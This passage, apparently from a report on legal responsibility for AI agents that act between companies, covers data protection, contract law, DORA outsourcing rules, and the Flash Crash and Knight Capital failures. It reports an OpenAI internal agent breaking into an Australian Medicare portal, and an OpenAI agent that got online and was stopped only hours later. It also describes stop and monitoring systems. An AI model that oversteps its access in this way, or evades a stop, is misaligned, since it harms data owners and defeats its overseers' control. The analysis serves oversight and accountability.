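B must impose the same data protection duties on C by contract, and B remains fully liable to the bank if C fails to fulfil them. The bank's instructions can therefore reach C through these contracts, even though A2A has no rule for relaying them. If an applicant withdraws and the bank tells B to stop processing the payslip, B must stop and ensure that C does too. But the GDPR doesn't specify whether a CancelTask request counts as a documented instruction, or how quickly B must act on it. The bank and B would have to agree on both, because C could finish reading the payslip before anyone at B read an emailed instruction.

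The processor rules help less with the misread payslips. A processor must report a personal data breach to the controller without undue delay, but the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security, such as a leak or an accidental deletion. C's agent misreads payslips even though every security measure works, so the reporting duty doesn't cover its errors. The controller is mainly responsible for keeping personal data accurate, so the bank would need a contract term requiring B to report wrong figures.

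### Contracts that agents conclude by themselves

B's agent can also commit B to a contract that no person has read. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

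Suppose the bank and B were American companies, and the bank's agent mistakenly ordered 48,000 income checks instead of 4,800, at 10 cents each. If B's agent accepted, the bank would owe $4,800 instead of $480. The bank couldn't get out of the contract merely because its lending officer never saw the order.

UETA offers some ways to undo mistakes. A person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can, under certain conditions, cancel its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This doesn't help the bank when its own agent makes the error. But the parties can agree on a procedure for catching errors. If one party follows it and the other doesn't, the first can cancel the effect of an error that the second would have caught by following it. For example, if the contract required B's agent to repeat any order above 10,000 checks and wait for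 confirmation, and B's agent skipped this step, the bank could cancel the mistaken order. In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

A sensible precaution for B is to let its agent accept only terms from a fixed list and send anything else to a person. UETA makes this more important because B can't rely on a later human review to decide whether a contract exists.

### The FTC's view of responsibility

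The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that businesses that use AI agents remain responsible when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes his reasoning that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson sees no need for new laws yet and wants to use the FTC's existing powers.

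Zweifel-Keegan expects these remarks to create an unofficial federal standard under which companies keep detailed logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions. That may be premature, because, as Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision supports the remarks. Ferguson also took a narrower view of suppliers' liability in an earlier dissent, written in 2024, about Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The dissent argued that a provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law.

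Together, the two positions suggest that B could not blame its agent for wrong income figures, but that an investigator would also ask what B knew and controlled. B's position would worsen if it kept selling the same checks as reliable after C reported the misread format. The FTC Act exempts banks, so in an American version of the example the FTC could pursue B and C but would have to leave bank A to other regulators.

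California law supports the same conclusion. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a firm sued over an AI system that it built, altered or used can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI, according to CPI. The law doesn't settle how B and C should share the cost.

### Whether a firm may turn another company's agent away

B can reject a task from the bank's agent or close the bank's account. No general law requires B to serve every caller, but its contract with the bank may require it to accept the bank's requests. Dominant platforms have less freedom to refuse. CPI reports that Meta had to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp during an EU antitrust investigation.

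Refusal is harder when the agent looks like an ordinary customer. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. But Perplexity chose not to have the browser send a signal identifying the agent, and Amazon needed that signal to block it.

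Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's.

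Amazon relied on Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures, a firm that combined users' social media accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this precedent lets a platform revoke a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords. Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was using the store, because the Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity replied that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store.

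The appeals court sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Writing for a three-judge panel, Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the CFAA applies to persons, that the Assistant is a tool, and that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers with it. Perplexity did not gain entry merely by sending instructions to the Assistant. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because it was mainly possible security risks and claims that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

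Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ban stays lifted, but the lawsuit has gone back to the district court.

The ruling does not give agents a right to enter any website. The judges did not order Amazon to serve the Assistant, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or under the CFAA if it exercised more control. The result also depends on how Comet works. Many other agents run on their provider's servers and contact websites from there, which would make it much harder to argue that the provider never accesses the website's computers.

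The bank's agent is closer to that second kind, because it runs on the bank's servers and calls B's servers directly. If B revoked the bank's access and the agent found another way in, B would have a better case than Amazon had. B can also recognise the agent by its token and stop it without affecting anyone else. An Amazon employee who notices an agent buying the wrong things may not be able to tell it from its user, and blocking the account would also lock out the customer.

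### Learning of an intrusion from the firm that caused it

A firm can refuse an agent's request only if it notices the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

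Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not agreed to deal with OpenAI's agent, so this was not a delegated task. But the portal resembled a confused deputy, because the server used its own permission to read its program files on behalf of an outsider. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

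| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it had the records from the start, but nobody there had recognised their importance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the next delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised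 access and its response.

Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that it noticed the intrusion before the email. Its logs may have contained traces, but without a warning, staff would have had to pick them out of ordinary traffic to a public website. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. After reading it, they took four days to confirm the flaw, so quicker notice from OpenAI could have let the agency fix it weeks earlier. Quicker notice could not have prevented the first intrusion, at around four or five in the morning, or recovered the data.

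Hacking law may do little to make the responsible firm disclose what happened. In Senate testimony summarised by Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits agents poorly because it applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. According to Brinsa, Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

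### What the law requires of B and what a contract must add

The table assumes that B is a processor in the EU and that the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

| What the bank may want from B | What the law already requires | What only a contract can secure |
|---|---|---|
| Use payslips only for the bank's checks | Yes, under the GDPR | Which messages from the bank's agent count as instructions |
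| Disclose C and D | Yes, if they handle personal data | Disclosure of suppliers that handle none |
| Stop a check and make C stop | Yes, if the bank instructs B to stop processing the data | A deadline in seconds or minutes |
| Report an intrusion | Yes, without undue delay, if it affects personal data | A fixed deadline and a contact who is on duty |
| Report misread payslips | No general duty | The duty itself, with a list of affected applications |
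| Accept the bank's requests | No general duty | Guaranteed service and notice before B cuts the bank off |

The bank can't get all these terms just by asking. If B is a large supplier with standard conditions, it may offer a small bank a list of its subcontractors and little else. The bank could then choose another supplier or check a sample of payslips itself.

An agreement about who bears responsibility also doesn't bind consumers or regulators, according to the law firm's analysis reported by CPI. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused can still bring a claim under data protection law, even if the bank and B have agreed that neither will pay. But normally only the bank can enforce B's promise to report misread payslips, and it must first suspect that something is wrong.

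## Financial outsourcing rules: the EU's DORA as a model

A small bank may not get better terms from B just by asking, but EU financial law requires it to insist on many of them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU. It rests on an old principle of financial supervision, that a firm remains responsible for work it outsources. The supervisor licenses bank A, not B. If the bank could answer a complaint by blaming a supplier, the supervisor would have to pursue whichever company performed each task.

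Under Article 28 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), financial firms that use technology suppliers "remain fully responsible" at all times for complying with DORA and financial services law. After the payslip fault, the supervisor can therefore demand an explanation from bank A without first working out whether B, C or D made the mistake. The bank can still claim compensation from B.

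DORA also avoids the AI Act's difficulty over whether B's agent is part of the bank's system. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, which Springlex's *Article 3 General requirements for the templates of the register of information* (2024) defines as digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". An income check that B sells every day fits this definition, whether an agent or fixed code performs it. If people at B read the payslips instead, the service might fall outside DORA. But Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines in September 2026 for suppliers of non-ICT services.

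### What the bank must settle with B

DORA requires more when a service supports a "critical or important function". Roughly, this is a function whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, or whose defective performance would put the firm in breach of financial law. Consumer lending is probably critical for bank A, which decides 4,800 applications a day and needs an income figure for each. A bank that makes only a few consumer loans could reasonably conclude that this lending is not critical or important, and it would then lose several of the rights below.

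For a critical function, Articles 28 to 30 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), DORA's official text, require the following.

| Instrument | What the bank must do | Use in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Register of suppliers | List its ICT contracts, mark those that support critical functions, and give the supervisor the register on request | Shows B, and C and D behind it |
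| Checks before contracting | Assess the supplier, conflicts of interest, and whether it would be hard to replace | Gives the bank a reason to ask B who reads the payslips |
| Contract terms | Agree on performance targets, reporting duties and rights of access, inspection and audit | Can set a target for correct incomes and open B's records |
| Termination rights | Be able to leave after a significant breach, or if monitoring reveals a threat to the service | Lets the bank drop B if the errors continue |
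| Exit plan | Document and test a way to move the work without disrupting customers | Prepares a replacement for B |

In the register's official templates, each supplier has a rank that shows its distance from the bank in the supply chain. Bank A's entries for the income check might look like this.

| Supplier | Rank | Customer | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | Bank A | Income checks |
| C | 2 | B | Payslip reading |
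| D | 2 | B | Model for B's agent |
| D | 3 | C | Model for C's agent |

The two entries for D would show the lending officer that B's and C's agents depend on the same model supplier. But the bank doesn't have to list every company in the chain. The duty focuses on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a critical service, including those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. This test works better for outages than for wrong answers. If B could replace C with another payslip reader within seconds, B might argue that C doesn't belong in the register, even though C's errors can determine who gets a loan.

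The performance targets may be more useful than the register for the payslip fault. Suppose the contract requires at least 99% of incomes to match the payslips. If B just meets that target, bank staff who check 48 payslips a day would expect to find two or three errors in a five-day week. If one payslip in twenty is misread, they would find about 12. The contract must also oblige B to report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. If accuracy is one of the agreed targets, B would have to report the misread payslips once it knew about them, which data protection law does not require.

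Audit rights let the bank inspect B at intervals it sets according to the risk. An auditor the bank appoints and the bank's supervisor can also inspect B, and all three can copy relevant documents. An inspection would reveal whether B ever compares C's figures with the payslips, but it would not let the lending officer follow an individual check as it happens.

The exit plan needs the most preparation. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets supervisor, tells firms they must always have an exit strategy for critical outsourcing. If bank A planned to check payslips itself, at two minutes each, 4,800 a day would take 160 hours, or 20 full-time staff. The bank could instead sign a second supplier, but that supplier's agent might also run on D's model.

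### What the bank must settle about C

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532*, in force since July 2025, adds detailed rules for subcontracting critical services. Before signing with B, the bank must decide whether B may use subcontractors. The bank may agree only if B can identify its subcontractors and name them to the bank, and has the staff and expertise to monitor them. The bank must also have the resources to monitor the risks itself, and must have assessed what would happen if a subcontractor failed. Each subcontractor must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as B does.

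Bank A has done almost none of this in the loan example. Its contract lets B use subcontractors, but the bank has never heard of C. If the income checks support a critical function, the bank is probably breaking the rules even when C reads every payslip correctly.

A compliant contract would make B responsible for C's work and require B to monitor C and report to the bank. B's contract with C would have to specify what C must report to B and, if the firms agree, directly to the bank. Direct reporting could save days, because a warning about the payslip format would not have to wait for somebody at B to pass it on.

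B must also tell the bank about any later material change to its subcontracting, early enough for the bank to assess the risk, and the contract must set a "reasonable notice period". B may go ahead only once the bank has approved the change or let the notice period end without objecting. If the bank considers the risk too high, it must object within that period and ask for modifications. The bank can reserve the right to end the contract if B ignores the objection, makes the change early or subcontracts a critical service without permission.

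The regulation doesn't define "material". Replacing C with another company would surely count. C's move to a newer version of D's model is a less clear case, because the companies in the chain stay the same. But a new model could easily introduce the misreading, so the bank should list model changes in the contract as a reason for notice.

### The article that the Commission removed

An earlier draft of these rules would have let the bank see more of the chain. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, wrote the draft as DORA required and submitted it in July 2024. According to Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*, Article 5 of the draft required contracts to let a financial firm monitor the supply chain and obtain the contractual documents between its supplier and the subcontractors, so Bank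 A could have read B's contract with C.

The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025 because it found that the authorities had exceeded their mandate, as the opinion they adopted in response explains (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). Under Article 30(5) of DORA, the authorities had to specify what a firm must "determine and assess" when it allows subcontracting of critical services. The Commission considered that rules on monitoring the chain were not specifically linked to the conditions for subcontracting, so Article 5 and its recital had to be removed. The opinion does not give cost or doubts about the usefulness of monitoring as a reason. Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* quotes the Commission's letter, which describes the objection as mainly about this "one specific aspect".

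The authorities accepted the deletion in March, and the Commission adopted the regulation later that month. The final version has a different Article 5, which covers notice of changes.

The deletion weakened the bank's position less than it might seem. The authorities pointed out that firms must still record subcontractors in the register and follow DORA's own rule on subcontracting, which requires them to assess whether long or complex chains would impair their monitoring. A recital of the final regulation calls it "essential" for firms to identify the overall chain. Dillon Eustace notes that the deleted article would have let the bank rely on B's information where appropriate. The bank might therefore never have monitored C directly, even under that article.

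The bank lost its legal basis for demanding B's contract with C. That contract would show whether C must test its agent on every payslip format and obey an instruction to stop. The bank can still ask to see it, but B can now reply that no rule requires B to share it.

### How long the bank's rights take to use

DORA leaves most deadlines to the contract. The table uses plausible deadlines, in working days, and assumes that the bank keeps using B's figures to decide loans in the meantime.

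| Right | Time | Wrong incomes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation from B | 1 day | 240 |
| Audit B or C | 10 days | 2,400 |
| Object to a new payslip reader | 30 days | None from the new reader, which cannot start yet |
| End the contract and move to another supplier | 90 days | 21,600 |

The right to object is the only one that works before any harm occurs, and it helps only if someone at the bank can tell in advance that the new reader is unreliable. The other rights are far too slow to stop the payslip fault.

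The lending officer would pause the loan agent instead, and could do so without DORA. The exit plan gives the officer less reason to hesitate, though, because 20 trained colleagues could take over the next day. Without them, a pause would leave 4,800 applicants a day waiting. DORA sets no deadline for B or C to halt a task, but the bank could add one to the performance targets, and an auditor could test whether B meets it.

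DORA does little to undo the damage. The contract must let the bank recover its data if B fails or the contract ends, but the supplier rules don't require anyone to reopen the refused applications.

### Agents found at run time

These rules assume that a firm knows its suppliers before it uses them. Suppose again that B's agent switches from C's payslip reader to company E's mid-task. If the checks are critical, B must first tell the bank about E and wait out the notice period. If the agent switches sooner, the bank can end the contract, provided it reserved that right. A shortlist of vetted readers, as under the AI Act, would avoid the wait if the bank approved it in advance.

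The answer is less certain if the bank's own agent finds E and calls it directly. DORA requires the bank to assess a supplier and sign a written contract before using its ICT service. But the definition of an ICT service covers services provided "on an ongoing basis", so a single call may not qualify, though 200 calls a day clearly would.

The hardest case is an agent that picks a different reader for each payslip. No single reader provides an ongoing service to the bank, although the bank depends on such readers all day. DORA's definition does not settle whether this arrangement is covered. A supervisor could treat the directory where the agent finds the readers as the ongoing service, or could regard the practice as a failure to manage ICT risk. The bank would gain little from showing that the definition does not apply, because it remains responsible for its lending under other financial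 law. It would still have to explain loan refusals based on figures from companies it had never assessed.

### Supervising model suppliers directly

Bank A has little influence over D, even with a complete register. DORA therefore lets the European Supervisory Authorities oversee suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose these suppliers. They collected the firms' registers and assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They then gave the suppliers they judged critical a chance to respond.

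The authorities published the first 19 names on 18 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable.

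Whether D is under direct supervision therefore depends on what kind of company it is. If D belonged to Google, the group's cloud business would already be on the list. If D were a specialist developer, it would not be on the list, even if every bank in the EU relied on its model through suppliers like B.

Supervision would not enable anyone to stop a wrong refusal. The authorities examine a supplier's governance and risk management, and they can request information, inspect suppliers and issue recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to state whether it will follow a recommendation (*Chapter V*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of DORA). As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend their use of the supplier. This could protect the financial system from a model supplier with poor security, but it is far too drastic a response to one misread payslip format.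 *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some EU subsidiaries are on the list but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and the financial regulators oversee them. A designated supplier must report serious incidents to both the regulators and the affected financial firms. D could in principle warn a bank directly, without going through C and B, but it would have to know that the bank depended on it. EU and British regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on such suppliers, according to Business Quarter.

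US and European supervisors were also asking banks about AI agents in October, according to a Reuters report relayed in Constantin's *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026). In November, the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports. The three European Supervisory Authorities' autumn risk update, summarised in the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026), names external dependencies and emerging technologies as key vulnerabilities. These questions and warnings may lead to rules for calls between companies' agents, but they don't yet give banks instructions for handling such calls.

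### Strengths and costs of the model

DORA's main strength is that one firm has to answer for the whole chain. B, C and the bank could dispute for months which of them is a provider under the AI Act, but the bank's financial supervisor can start with the bank on the first day. The bank then has a strong reason to find out what C did. Third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This figure shows why firms need to manage their suppliers, but not whether DORA has made failures rarer.

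The law also gives a small bank some bargaining power. B cannot lawfully sell a critical service to any EU bank without granting audit rights, so it has to accept them if its business depends on income checks for lenders. The bank has less power over D, because European banks may be a small part of D's business. D is unlikely to admit auditors from every bank that depends on it through another company. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an audit would affect the supplier's other customers, and banks will probably receive a certificate or a shared audit report. Such a document may show that D protects its data well, but it would be unlikely to reveal the payslip fault.

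The map of the chain depends on accurate registers. In a 2024 trial run, the European Supervisory Authorities found that only 6.5% of almost 1,000 registers passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. Many of these errors were presumably minor. The questions listed on the European Banking Authority's *Article 28* page suggest that firms struggled with the register's scope and with individual fields. Data checks can't find a subcontractor that the bank doesn't know about. If B never mentions C, bank A can submit a register that passes every check but omits C, the company reading its payslips. The authorities use the same registers to identify critical suppliers, so they could underestimate how many banks depend on D.

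The rules are a heavier burden for small firms relative to their size. The subcontracting regulation requires firms to take their size and risk into account, but a bank that makes 50 loans a day has to understand the same chain of subcontractors as one that makes 4,800. The smaller bank may prefer a large supplier that has the documents ready, and if many small banks do the same, the rules could increase the supplier concentration they are meant to control.

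DORA would be harder to copy in industries without a supervisor that licenses and inspects firms. A travel company could promise to keep a register and an exit plan for its booking agents, but often nobody would check. The paperwork would also cost more than refunding a wrongly booked flight. DORA's approach makes more sense for hospitals or electricity networks, which already answer to a regulator and where an agent's mistake can do harm that a refund can't repair.

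## Failures at machine speed: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

A bank's rights under DORA take days or weeks to use, but automated systems can do serious damage in minutes. Two failures in US share trading show how far people can intervene at that speed. In the 2010 Flash Crash, programs belonging to many firms drove prices down together. In 2012, faulty software cost a single firm, Knight Capital, $460 million while its staff looked for the cause. The programs followed fixed rules and used no language models, so the cases are evidence about speed and responsibility rather than AI.

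### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a joint report that autumn.

At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other firms traded more.

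High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. In 14 seconds, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading made the market look busy, so the fund's program sold faster.

By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold a net 80,000 by then, while those who wanted to add to theirs had bought only 50,000. Prices could collapse without any of the programs malfunctioning. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between AI agents can cause similar failures, which no single organisation's controls can reach.

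An automatic pause at the exchange ended the fall in futures. At 2:45:28, software at CME, which runs the E-Mini market, stopped trading for five seconds because further sales threatened to push the price below a set range. According to IFM, a financial training institute, firms could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Buyers then returned and the price rose.

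CME Group (2010) credits the pause with restoring balance to the market. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, since the price reached its low just as the pause began. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose. The pause therefore worked without anyone identifying the seller or stopping its program. It lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to understand what is happening, so programs probably placed most of the new orders.

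Trading in individual shares got worse at about the same time. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had systems that automatically paused trading when prices moved sharply. Each firm had good reason to stop until it understood the situation, but because many stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers. Some sellers' orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent that firms never expected anyone to accept.

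Circuit breakers automatically pause activity when a measured limit is passed. The US already had market-wide circuit breakers, but none took effect that day, according to passages of the official report quoted by Benzinga. The indices had not fallen far enough to trigger them. In June, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule as a five-minute halt on all US exchanges after a share's price moves 10% within five minutes.

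The exchanges also undid some of the damage. After the close, they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40, according to SEC testimony. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share for one cent got it back, but a sale at $20 stood because the price was only 50% lower.

The choice of 60% also had a drawback. Trading firms told investigators that the process was not transparent, and the official report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. A firm that buys a falling share often sells something else to limit its risk. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm is left with the sale.

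### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares. Its routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a software update went wrong.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with that setting switched on, the seven updated servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg had once stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter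 it relied on and never retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. On average, it made nearly 1,500 trades and lost about $170,000 per second.

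Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but its monitoring tool did not display the limit or send an alert, and could not block orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

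The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. The team made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left Power Peg to process orders there too. Disconnecting the router would not have required understanding the fault. But Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the SEC concluded that it needed one.

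Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) calls the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule makes the firm that can act responsible, much as DORA makes bank A responsible for its suppliers. Knight could have stopped its failure without help from another firm. In the Flash Crash, the fund could have stopped its own program and removed one large seller, but only the exchange could pause everyone's trades at once.

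### How much happens before a stop

The harm that an automated system does before someone stops it depends on its speed and on four delays:

actions before a stop = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to take effect)

At Knight, senior staff noticed the positions almost immediately and spent nearly all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. In a chain of companies, passing on such a decision can take much longer, because the person who notices the fault and the person who can act on it work for different firms.

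Bank A's loan agent decides ten applications a minute, and one in twenty contains a payslip that C's agent misreads. Suppose first that the bank runs all three agents itself, and that an accuracy check alerts its staff after 30 minutes. The staff take eight minutes to decide what to do and one minute to send the stop order, and the agent takes another minute to stop.

Now suppose the same alert reaches C's engineer. C's agent reads most formats correctly, so the engineer leaves it running and emails B. B's support team reads the email an hour later and emails the bank, whose staff read that message after another hour. Staff at each firm need eight minutes to decide.

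| Delay | One firm | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decide | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Deliver the order | 1 minute | 121 minutes |
| Take effect | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 40 minutes | 176 minutes |
| Loan decisions in that time | 400 | 1,760 |
| Decisions using a misread payslip | 20 | 88 |

If the lending officer tried to stop C by withdrawing its token instead, the last delay would include the token's remaining lifetime. A faster switch at the bank would barely change the total delay for three firms, because two hours of it are spent waiting for someone to read an email. A telephone number that someone always answers would reduce the delay far more.

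C's engineer could avoid the wait by making the agent return an error for the faulty format. The change takes effect at C after 40 minutes, as in the one-firm case. If the bank's agent sets aside applications without a verified income, only 20 decisions use a wrong income. If it rejects them, the next 68 applicants with that format are still refused loans before the bank reads its email.

### A stop within 35 seconds

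OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's own research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that when a job next requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if someone has ordered a stop. The delay arises because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request it covers. OpenAI says it has separate arrangements for the models it offers to customers, so D could not simply use such a system to stop C's agent.

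In 35 seconds, bank A's agent would decide about six applications, while Knight's router would have made around 52,000 trades and lost almost $6 million. A system as fast as Knight's needs automatic limits as well as human oversight.

The 35 seconds cover only the last two delays. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, stopping the activity takes about an hour, enough time for some 600 loan decisions. The rule also settles what staff should do when they are unsure, which Knight's staff had to work out for themselves.

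In practice, stopping an agent can take longer than the target. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September, before the announcement of Control Room. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Bank A's agent would have decided about 1,600 applications in that time. OpenAI ran the agent, the monitoring and the computers, so it did not have to contact another firm.

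### When AI agents serve different users

It is uncertain whether agents built on language models could produce anything like the Flash Crash, but experiments show that they can do badly together even when each acts in good faith for its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single agent that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings where users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar.

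In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to get their jobs done overnight. Together, the jobs needed more computing than the shared budget allowed, so the agents had to prioritize. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
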